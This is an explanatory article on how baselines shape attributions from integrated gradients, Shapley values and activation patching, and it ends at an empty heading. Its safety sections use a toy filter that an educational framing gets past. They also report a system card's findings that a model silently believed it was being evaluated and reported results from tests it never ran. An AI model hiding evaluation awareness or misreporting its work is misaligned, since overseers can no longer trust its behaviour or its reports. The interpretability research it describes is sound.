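# How the choice of baseline shapes what interpretability says about AI safety

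## What a baseline is and why an explanation needs one

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the output it does by examining its inputs and the numbers it computes along the way. Most of its methods work by comparison. The analyst runs the network on the input of interest, picks a baseline to compare it with (such as a blank input, a reworded prompt, or an average over many texts), and bases the explanation on the difference. With a different baseline, the same method can give a different explanation of the same network.

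An explanation needs a baseline because it answers why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose a chatbot turns down a request and someone asks, "Why did the model refuse?" The question has no complete answer until we know what the refusal is being compared with. The questioner may have expected a full reply or a reply with a warning, or may have noticed that the chatbot answered an almost identical request a minute earlier. Different facts are relevant in each case.

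Philosophers call explanations of this form contrastive. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, uses the term "foil" for the outcome the questioner expected instead. In its example, a woman named Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. The survey also reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that contrastive explanations are generally easier to give than complete ones, because the explainer can skip whatever the actual outcome and the foil have in common.

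A foil can be hypothetical or real. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which builds a formal causal model of the idea, separates "why this output rather than the one I expected?" from "why this output now, when the algorithm gave another one another time?" Interpretability methods mostly address the second question, because they need a second case that the network can process, and the baseline provides it. The result is misleading if an analyst reports it as the answer to "why did the model refuse?" without mentioning the second case.

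### What a language model computes and what the methods compare

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains to people outside the field how a language model works. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which refines them. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position draw on information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model produces one token this way, appends it to the text and runs again.

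A refusal is a string of tokens such as "I can't help with that", and nothing in the process that produces it is labeled "refusal". To study refusal, an analyst has to reduce it to a number. This could be, for example, the difference between the scores of a refusing first word and a complying one, or the share of a set of prompts that the model refuses.

With a number in hand, the analyst can ask what moved it. Attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its contribution, and they compare the input with a reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods whose scores add up to a total. If f is the output score, x the input and x′ the reference, the total that most of these methods divide up is

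f(x) − f(x′).

The reference is therefore part of the quantity to be explained. It may be a row of zeros, the average of the data, a random training example, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. Sarpong and Commey say that every method in this family needs a reference, implicitly or explicitly, and that no method is free of assumptions.

Activation patching compares one run of the model with another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The analyst runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment reveals little about anything the prompts share. Both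 call for the name of a city, so an activation that encodes "a city comes next" would be much the same in either run, and swapping it would change little, however much the model relies on it.

Other methods compare whole sets of prompts. A steering vector is usually the average activation on one set minus the average on another, and researchers add it to the model's activations to change its behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell two sets of activations apart. In both cases the second set is the baseline. If one set is harmful requests and the other is cooking questions, the difference includes harmfulness and everything else that distinguishes the two sets.

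### A model with two features

A very small model shows how much can turn on the reference. Take a filter that gives each request a harm score and blocks requests that score high. It registers two features: *a* is 1 if the request is about a dangerous subject and 0 if not, and *b* is 1 if the request has an educational framing and 0 if not. The score is

f(a, b) = a(1 − b).

A dangerous subject by itself scores 1, and an educational framing lowers the score to 0. Suppose someone asks, for a course on household safety, which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The request has both features (a = 1 and b = 1), so it scores 0 and the filter lets it through.

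| Request | a | b | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Educational framing alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dangerous subject without the framing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The actual request | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The framing's measured effect depends on the baseline. It appears to have no effect when the baseline is an empty request, because the empty request and the actual request both score 0, and adding the framing alone to the empty request leaves the score at 0. If the baseline is instead the same request without the framing, adding the framing lowers the score from 1 to 0 and is the only reason the filter did not block the request.

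Neither calculation contains a mistake. But a safety tester who wants to know whether people can get past the filter by claiming a good purpose needs the comparison with the unframed request, and would miss the weakness altogether by looking only at the change from an empty one. (Attribution methods also have to divide the difference between the two features, and a total of zero can hide a positive share and a negative share that cancel.)

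### Reference, control and untouched model

So far "baseline" has meant the reference inside a method. Researchers also use the word for the control in an experiment, the condition that shows how large an effect would appear even if the factor under study did not matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 short patient histories from a set of medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. For comparison, they reworded one sentence in each history without changing its meaning, and the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% is not, on its own, evidence of gender bias.

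In both halves of that experiment, the researchers measure changes from the original history, which is the reference. The paraphrase is the control. Without it, a reader would know that the answers changed, but not whether changing the gender caused this or whether any edit would have. Yang and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. After they added controls, only 5 of 120 tests reached statistical significance. Using the same procedure, they also found clear gender bias when a model guessed occupations from biographies, so this kind of control does not erase every effect.

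"Baseline" can also mean the model before any intervention. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, uses refusal as its worked example. An analyst replaces an activation with a chosen value and checks how often the model refuses. To interpret the result, the analyst must compare it with the model's ordinary refusal rate or the rate under another intervention. Even then, the paper argues, the result shows only that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that the analyst has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

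One steering experiment can involve a reference, a control and an untouched model. A researcher builds a "refusal" vector by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts, the reference, from those on harmful ones. When she adds the vector, the model refuses more often than it did untouched. As a control, she then adds a random vector of the same length instead, to see whether any vector of that size would have the same effect. The refusal vector may raise the refusal rate well above the untouched model's but barely above the control's. It may also pass both comparisons and still represent something other than refusal, because the reference prompts were badly chosen. It is clearest to use "baseline" only for the reference and to call the others the control and the untouched model.

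### What a good reference has to do

Researchers usually want a baseline to show what the model does when a feature is absent. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025), a study of image classifiers, requires that a baseline remove information without being too far from the inputs the model was trained on. A model's response to an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in its training data, may reveal little about how the model normally works.

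A baseline value that looks empty can still carry information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. Setting blood sugar to zero does not amount to leaving it out, because a blood sugar of zero is fatal, and a model that has correctly learned the danger of low values will treat zero as a sign of danger. Black pixels pose a similar problem. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with an all-black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even where black pixels make up the object. Choosing a baseline in which each pixel is as far as possible from its actual value would avoid this, but such an image is close to a photographic negative and so contains a lot of information about the original.

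Failures of the other demand can be harder to notice. Analysts often black out or mask parts of an image, assuming that this only removes information. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which masking irrelevant regions of medical images pushes a classifier towards "healthy" while the tumour is still in plain view. Because the masking itself acts as evidence, an analyst who scored the masked regions by the change in output would credit them with importance they do not have.

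The demands conflict because networks are trained on real inputs, which are full of information. Removing that information tends to produce an input unlike any the network was trained on, while a realistic replacement adds information of its own. To measure removal, Picard and colleagues recorded how far the classifier's output scores fell as the reference replaced more of the image. To measure strangeness, they recorded how far the altered image lay from its nearest normal neighbour in the model's internal representation. None of the existing references they tried did well on both measures, and those that removed information efficiently pushed images off-distribution faster. With most of the references, the model still confidently predicted some class even when the reference filled the entire image. The team then computed a reference for each model by optimising an image to bring the activations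 in the model's second-to-last layer to zero. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

Language models are awkward in their own way, since most of them have no natural blank. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the point by contrast with *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026)

A language model trained to fill in hidden tokens learns to treat a special mask token as "no information at this position", so the mask is a meaningful baseline for it. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next token and never get this training, so an all-zero vector or a padding token is just a strange input to them.

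Requiring a reference to remove information also means specifying what that information is about. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that a reference can leave a medical classifier's score near neutral without depicting what a doctor would accept as the absence of disease. It argues for counterfactual references, such as a realistic healthy version of a diseased scan. The unframed request in the two-feature model is a reference of this kind, since it removes the framing, keeps the subject, and is still a request that someone might send. The resulting answer is narrower, because the comparison can reveal nothing about the subject that both requests share.

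### Why the choice matters for AI safety

Developers now report interpretability findings in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigation with a tool that translates activations into plain-language descriptions. In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model believed its situation was a fake test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. In others, they indicated that it believed it was being evaluated, although it never mentioned this. In one coding session, the model reported results from tests it had no means of running, and the descriptions at those tokens referred to an invented experiment. Anthropic judged that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported interpretability evidence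 that the model was aware that some of its actions were transgressive while it took them.

How strongly such findings support a conclusion depends on what they are compared with. The investigation of Mythos 5.1 covered transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. A description such as "this is a graded exercise" is much more informative if it is rare in ordinary conversations than if it appears everywhere.

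Evaluation awareness scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 is the level at which the internal evidence ties the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that reports these figures from the system card, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Earlier models are a suitable baseline for judging whether awareness is growing, but measuring its effect requires the same model in the same situation without the awareness. Audits that try to produce that condition by steering have to choose baselines of their own.

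## Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients

The baseline is a term in the integrated gradients formula, so the effect of changing it is easy to follow. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to fix a problem with plain gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input feature changes slightly, and it can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. In the paper's example, the output rises with the input x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

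Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients all the way along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

Here x is the input, x′ the baseline and f the output score, while α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the term in front of it is the distance the feature travels. So each score is a distance times an average slope. In practice the analyst averages the gradients at evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the exact answer. (Researchers also apply the formula to a model's internal components, to find circuits.)

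The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, write g(α) for the output at each point on the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient for feature i. Integrating this slope from 0 to 1 therefore gives the sum of the integrated-gradients scores. The same integral equals g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

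This argument holds for any baseline, so completeness can't be used to distinguish a good baseline from a bad one. It is still a useful check on the arithmetic, since if the scores don't add up to the total, the calculation needs more points on the line.

### The two-feature filter from three baselines

The filter introduced earlier scores a request as f(a, b) = a(1 − b), where a marks a dangerous subject and b an educational framing. The question about cleaning products has both features, so its input is (1, 1) and its score is 0. The gradient for a is 1 − b, and the gradient for b is −a.

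The line from the empty request (0, 0) passes through the points (α, α). Along this line, 1 − α averages 0.5 and −α averages −0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so these averages are also the scores. The same steps give the other two rows.

| Baseline | Harm score at the baseline | Score for a | Score for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty request (0, 0) | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Same subject, no framing (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
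| Same framing, harmless subject (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with an empty request, the dangerous subject raised the harm score and the framing lowered it by the same amount. Compared with the unframed request, the framing alone took the score from 1 to 0. Compared with a harmless request in the same framing, neither feature had any effect. This last result is correct but narrow, because it shows only that a dangerous subject doesn't change the score once the framing is in place. A tester who took it as a general account of the filter would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters, even though the framing is what stops the subject from raising the score.

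Any feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, because its distance from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero. This is often what the analyst wants, but it is misleading when the baseline value is itself evidence for the prediction. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for a skin cancer classifier because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and that baseline would give the dark lesion no importance.

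The baseline also affects the attributions less visibly, by determining the line along which gradients are taken. The filter's score never rises above 0.25 on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the line misses the unframed request, which scores 1. The gradients come from requests with, say, 40% of a dangerous subject and 40% of a framing, which nobody could send. Real networks have the same problem. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee plotted an image classifier's output along the line and found that it rose quickly near the baseline and then flattened. Much of the attribution therefore came from images that were still close to the baseline and looked little like the photograph. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that even a line between two physically possible states of the weather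 can pass through impossible ones.

### The original advice and where it fails

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is near zero. The attributions then add up to roughly f(x), so a reader can treat them as dividing up the output itself. They also say the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal. The near-zero check does not guarantee this, because someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant" but is still full of content.

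"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a solid black image as the baseline for images and an all-zero embedding for text (an embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input). The paper acknowledges that no text corresponds to an all-zero embedding. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the limiting case of unimportance.

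The near-zero check is a poor way to choose a baseline for the two-feature filter. It accepts (0, 0) and (0, 1), which give different explanations, and rejects (1, 0), the only one of the three that shows the framing lowering the score from 1 to 0. A baseline score of zero makes the attributions easier to read, but it doesn't make the comparison relevant to the tester's question.

Sometimes a model has no neutral baseline until researchers train one into it. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), the researchers wanted their model to predict a neutral 0.5 for an empty molecule, so they filled two thirds of each training batch with copies of the empty molecule, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0. This worked, but they then explained a model they had altered to suit the explanation method.

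"Absence of signal" is also hard to define, as the blood sugar example showed. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that when a feature uses the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to label four categories, zero is just one of the categories.

### The alternatives to black and zero

A random-noise baseline has no fixed colour, so it does not produce near-zero scores for one colour across the whole image. A baseline pixel can still happen to be close in colour to the matching image pixel, which then scores near zero. Averaging the scores over many random baselines reduces this problem.

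Blurring the input removes detail, which matches what people mean by missing information. But it also biases the result toward edges and fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under the blur and so receives little attribution.

An average over the dataset has typical values for every feature, but the combination may never occur. Higgs and colleagues raise this problem for weather and climate models, where the system may never be in the mean state. They do see an advantage in having to name a baseline, because doing so makes clear what question is being asked. A forecast, for example, could be compared with the seasonal norm or with another forecast.

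Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that a baseline should be uninformative to the model, regardless of how it looks to people. Tan uses a gradient-guided search to find the input that makes the model's class probabilities as even as possible. The definition is clear, but more than one input can satisfy it. If the filter's score is read as a probability, the model is maximally unsure wherever the score is 0.5, which includes both (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5). The attributions to a and b are +0.25 and −0.75 with the first baseline, and 0 and −0.5 with the second. The warning about the microscope applies here too, since a search based only on the output can end on an input that is neutral without being empty.

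Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, add conditions that narrow the choice. They want the baseline to be the closest point to the input that lies both within the range of real data and on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half. Their search starts from an example and steps towards randomly chosen examples of whichever class currently has the lower probability, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches one half. In the filter, the closest boundary point with both features between 0 and 1 is (1, 0.5), the same dangerous request with the framing feature at 0.5. Using this point as the baseline gives all the credit to the framing, much as using the unframed request does.

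Using the closest point on the boundary as the baseline is meant to get the sign of the scores right. Biomedical researchers want to know whether a larger value of some measurement pushes a patient towards a diagnosis or away from it. A line from a distant baseline may cross the boundary several times and mix gradients from different parts of it. In tests by Morasso and colleagues, distant baselines produced both positive and negative scores, while the closest point produced only positive ones. However, they chose the closest point because the line from it follows the gradient, which tends to make the scores positive, so positive scores do not independently confirm the explanation. All their datasets were synthetic, and the largest had 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of them informative.

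Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines rather than choosing one. The baselines are real inputs, usually drawn from the training data. Completeness still holds, in that the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over those baselines. In practice, each sample uses one random baseline and one random point on the line between it and the input, and the total converges more slowly than with a fixed baseline.

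This removes the blindness to any single value, but the analyst still has to decide which inputs to draw. Suppose 90% of the requests reaching the filter have neither feature, 9% have only an educational framing and 1% have only a dangerous subject. Weighting the rows of the table by these shares gives a score of +0.45 for the subject and −0.46 for the framing, close to the scores from an empty request. The comparison a safety tester needs, with an unframed dangerous request, has a weight of 1%. If the tester draws baselines only from such requests, the framing scores −1 again.

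### What the comparisons found

Most comparisons of these options use some form of deletion test. The analyst removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls, on the assumption that a good explanation finds the features that matter most. But removing a feature means replacing it with something, so the test needs its own baseline.

Early tests did not settle which baseline is best, and Sturmfels and colleagues did not name one in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They first replaced the top-scoring pixels in 1,000 correctly classified photographs with either average values or blurred ones. Uniform noise and expected gradients over the training data did best in most of these tests, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred. In a second kind of test, they removed a box around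 the centre of the highlighted area, and all the baselines performed about the same, only slightly better than a random map.

Haug and colleagues ran a similar test on tabular data instead of images. They combined six baselines with four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two methods that estimate Shapley values, on five datasets covering spam, credit card fraud, crime rates, reoffending and physical activity. They replaced the top-scoring features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. No baseline was best in every case. Uniform noise, one of the better choices for photographs, was often little or no better than a random ranking, and so was the maximum-distance baseline, which sets each feature as far from its real value as possible. A constant value, blur, Gaussian noise and a sample of training data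 all did reasonably well.

Tan compared eleven baselines on three image classifiers, two trained on handwritten digits and one, ResNet18, on small colour photographs. The table gives the average scores for some of the baselines. A higher score means that removing the highlighted pixels left the model more uncertain.

| Baseline | Digits, fully connected network | Digits, convolutional network | Photographs, ResNet18 |
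|---|---|---|---|
| Random map, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blur | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Average of training data | 0.274 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, any image | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

A different baseline performed best on each model. Tan's test also replaces the removed pixels with the maximum-entropy baseline, which could favour that baseline, although Gaussian noise still outperformed it on the photographs.

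Picard and colleagues tested this suspicion. They used the deletion test to score more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, then repeated the scoring with different replacement values. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value, so a researcher could choose one that favoured a particular method.

The same thing happens in a linear model, so the complexity of neural networks is not the cause. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ looks more important. If the test instead adds random noise that averages 0.5, the output shifts by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ looks more important. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives scores of 3 and 5, which agree with the zeroing test, while the plain gradients, 3 and 1, agree with the noise test.

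The insertion test works in reverse, starting with an image made entirely of the baseline and putting back the highest-scoring pixels. Across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, Picard and colleagues found that its rankings changed much less on the same network. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still off-distribution, so the test may mostly reward methods that quickly bring the image back into distribution.

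Filling the gap with a realistic generated background is still subject to the trade-off described earlier between removing information and keeping images close to normal. One example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow because it scored highest, the image generator fills the gap with more snow, so the evidence the classifier relies on is still there.

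### Text classifiers and safety findings

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidate baselines for text inputs to RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words: zeros, the mask token, the padding token that fills out short inputs, and the average of all the input embeddings.

Researchers who prefer the mask token to padding give different reasons. According to *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023), the padding embedding is untrained and so might happen to lie close to a particular word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) suggests instead that training may have altered the padding embedding. It also tests directly whether each baseline gives a near-zero output. With mask tokens, the model's output was 1.36 for an input of one token, 0.48 for ten and 0.05 for 25. With padding, it stayed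 between 0.69 and 1.40 at every length tested, up to 100 tokens. In that model, only the mask gave a near-zero output, and only for longer inputs.

These differences matter for safety classifiers, but very little work tests them. No published study appears to have compared baselines for integrated gradients on a classifier of harmful requests. The closest experiment, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), included a classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments. The researchers planted made-up tokens in some of the training examples and let those tokens determine the label. Models trained on this data scored at least 99.7% on test examples whose labels could be determined only from the planted tokens, while models trained without it scored 50%. The researchers therefore knew which tokens a correct explanation had to rank highest.

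Researchers tested whether eight versions of integrated gradients could find tokens planted in a classifier's input. The versions used either zero or a special token (mask or "unknown") as the baseline, and varied the number of steps and the form of the output. The researchers concluded that such details, including the baseline, can significantly affect whether a method finds the planted tokens. This design is stronger than a deletion test because the right answer is known in advance. But the classifiers were small by current standards, and a planted token is a simpler cue than the wording that makes a chatbot refuse.

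Other safety work often uses a single baseline. The hate-speech detector in *HCDIR* (2023) uses a row of padding tokens, on the grounds that the output should be neutral for that input. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses integrated gradients, a Shapley-based method and the removal of single words to look for words that trigger needless refusals. Agreement between methods is somewhat reassuring, but it does not replace varying the baseline within one of them.

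The choice of baseline can affect findings about evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked two of Microsoft's Phi-3 language models to label 300 prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They then used integrated gradients, with an all-zero embedding as the baseline, to find the tokens behind each label. The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. They infer that the smaller model matches surface patterns, such as multiple-choice formatting, while the larger one draws on the whole context.

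The gap may be real, but an all-zero embedding is a weak basis for claiming it, because these models never learned to treat that embedding as missing text. A zero baseline also makes the distance term equal to the token's whole embedding, so tokens with long vectors can score highly for that reason alone. The two models have different embeddings, so this effect may differ between them.

Singh and Chaudhary discarded the scores of the instruction tokens around each prompt, so the scores they kept need not add up to the difference in output. A baseline with the same instructions and a different prompt would have given those tokens a score of zero, and the remaining scores would still have added up to the difference. If that prompt were an ordinary user request, the scores would also be more useful, because they would show what makes the text look more like a test than a real request does.

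Singh and Chaudhary also measured the models' behaviour directly. When they rewrote prompts to remove the tokens associated with testing, the smaller model changed its label from evaluation to deployment 59.5% of the time and the larger one 48.0%. This result fits their account, but it is less informative about the 70% and 45% figures, because a rewrite can change the label whether the signal is concentrated in a few tokens or spread over many.

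## Choosing how features are made absent in Shapley attribution

Shapley attribution switches features on one by one, whereas integrated gradients moves them all from their baseline values to their real values at the same time. Shapley attribution therefore needs a rule for what the model receives in place of the features that are still off. This rule is its baseline, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

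The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out a payoff that several players earned together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose we know the profit v(S) for every possible group S. Let the employees arrive one at a time in a random order, and note how much the profit rises when employee i walks in. The average rise over all possible orders is i's Shapley value:

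φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of employees, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The players' values add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody). Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value. A player who never adds anything gets zero. If two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of that player's values in the two games.

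To explain a model, analysts treat its features as the players and define v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are known. A model cannot run on part of an input, so the analyst has to fill in the rest, and Shapley's theorem does not specify how. The theorem gives a unique set of scores for each v, but a single model can have many v's. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless for model explanation as practised, and Sarpong and Commey call v "often the most consequential modelling choice".

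### Four ways to fill in the missing features

| Choice | What replaces the absent features | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Values from one chosen input x′ | f(known features from x, the rest from x′) |
| Independent replacement | Values from random examples in a reference dataset, regardless of the known features | Average of f over those mixtures |
| Conditional replacement | Values from examples that match the known features | Average of f over the matching examples |
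| Causal replacement | Values that would result if someone set the known features in the real world | Average of f after that change |

A fixed baseline is the simplest option, but zero is as arbitrary here as it is for integrated gradients. In a linear model that Chen, Covert and colleagues describe, an all-zero baseline gives a man's gender a score of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1.

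Independent replacement avoids relying on one baseline input because it gives the average of the fixed-baseline scores over the reference dataset, as Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) show in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. Most methods in SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the best-known software for Shapley explanations, use this rule.

Conditional replacement is harder to compute because few examples match the known feature values exactly. Hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, for instance. Analysts usually train a second model to estimate the missing features, but they can do little to check its estimates. Causal replacement requires knowing which features cause which, and Chen, Covert and colleagues note that this is unknown in the vast majority of applications. Where it is known, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows how to separate a feature's direct effect from its effect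 through other features.

Many papers call independent replacement "interventional" because it intervenes on the model's inputs, but others use that word for the causal version.

### The two-feature filter again

The filter scores a request as f(a, b) = a(1 − b), where a is 1 if the subject is dangerous and b is 1 if the request has the framing. The question about cleaning products is (1, 1), so it scores 0. Suppose that 50% of requests in the reference data are (0, 0), 10% are (1, 0), and 40% are (1, 1).

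| Features known | v, independent replacement | v, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Subject only (a = 1) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Framing only (b = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When no features are known, v is the average score in the data. Only the unframed dangerous requests score 1, and they make up 10% of the data. Any request with the framing scores 0, so v is 0 in the last two rows.

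The two rules differ only when the subject alone is known. Independent replacement sets a to 1 and draws b from the whole dataset. Since 60% of requests have no framing, the average score is 0.60. Conditional replacement draws b only from requests with a dangerous subject. These make up 50% of the data, and those with no framing make up 10%, so the average score is 0.20.

Two features can be added in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half. In the lines below, the first bracket is the change when the feature is added first, and the second is the change when it is added last.

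Independent replacement:

- Subject: ½ × [(0.60 − 0.10) + (0 − 0)] = +0.25
- Framing: ½ × [(0 − 0.10) + (0 − 0.60)] = −0.35

Conditional replacement:

- Subject: ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0 − 0)] = +0.05
- Framing: ½ × [(0 − 0.10) + (0 − 0.20)] = −0.15

Both pairs add up to −0.10, which is the request's score of 0 minus the average score of 0.10. The conditional scores are smaller because the two features often occur together in this data. Four in five dangerous requests have the framing, so learning that the subject is dangerous already suggests that the filter will let the request through.

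Averaging fixed baselines confirms the independent scores. From (0, 0) and (1, 0), the scores for subject and framing match the integrated-gradients ones (+0.5 and −0.5, then 0 and −1), and from (1, 1) both are 0. Weighting these by 50%, 10% and 40% gives +0.25 and −0.35. (The two methods do not always agree. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi get 180 and 36 from integrated gradients and 170 and 46 from Shapley values.)

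The causal scores depend on an assumption about which feature causes the other, and the data cannot confirm it. If people add an educational framing because their subject is dangerous, setting the subject also changes the framing, and the causal scores equal the conditional scores. If the framing comes first, for example because a course leads its students to ask about hazards, setting the subject does not change the framing, and the causal scores equal the independent scores.

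### Credit for unused features

The main objection to conditional replacement is that it can credit a feature the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example in which the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), knowing either feature raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because x₂ reveals x₁. The two features therefore split the increase and get 0.25 each. Under independent replacement, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

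This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional replacement still gave the other seven non-zero scores. They warn that a fairness analyst could wrongly conclude that a model is sensitive to a feature it ignores. They also found the method fragile when it relies on exact matches in the data. If every value in a patient's record is unique to that patient, any one value identifies the patient, and all ten features get the same score.

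Janzing and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion between a feature in the world and the number that goes into the program. Height and weight are linked in people, but an analyst can change the height entry without changing the weight entry. Janzing and colleagues argue that dropping a feature means intervening on its entry, and that the other entries should not change in response, because the question is how the program responds to its inputs. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should not have defined SHAP with conditional averages. The independent averages they used to compute it, which they meant only as an approximation, were the correct choice, and bringing the computation closer to the conditional definition makes SHAP worse.

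Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single explicit baseline, partly because the analyst can fit it to the question. For someone denied a loan, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero, so the explanation can focus on things the applicant can change. They object to random baselines because two features that play identical roles can get different scores. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂ and the input is (2, 2), but x₁ averages 1.9 in the data and x₂ averages 1.5, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is sensible, since x₂ is further from its average and so did more to move the output away from the average output.

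### Answers from impossible inputs

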